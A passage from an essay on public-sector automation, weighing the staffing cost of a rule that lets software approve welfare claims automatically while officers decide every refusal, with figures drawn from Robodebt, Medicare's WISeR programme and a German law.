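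The rule also takes time and money. Engin and colleagues themselves say that a government fails the public if it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve people's lives. Suppose an agency handles 50,000 benefit claims a year and each takes an officer an hour. The agency needs about 30 full-time officers, and claimants have to wait for them. If software immediately approved the 40,000 straightforward claims and officers decided only the 10,000 it would have refused, the agency would need about six officers.

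An arrangement like this would protect people from automated refusals while letting most of them get their money sooner. Medicare's WISeR programme has a similar rule for refusals. A 2017 German law instead lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if legislation allows it and the decision involves no discretion. Engin and colleagues might not accept the automatic approvals if every welfare decision belongs to the core, but a claimant who gets what she asked for has little reason to want an official to blame.

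The officers would also need enough time to disagree with the software. Engin and colleagues warn that the pressure to defer to a system grows as it performs better, and they call such deference "delegation by another name". Elish expects an official who is formally responsible but has 29 seconds per case to take the blame. Requiring a human decision without paying for the staff could therefore make the official worse off without making the claimant any freer.

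Robodebt gives a rough idea of the cost of human review. Spending an hour of an officer's time on each of 20,000 letters a week would have required 500 full-time staff. If each cost A$100,000 a year, four years of review would have cost A$200 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, more than twice as much. An agency whose software is nearly always right would save much less by hiring the same officers.
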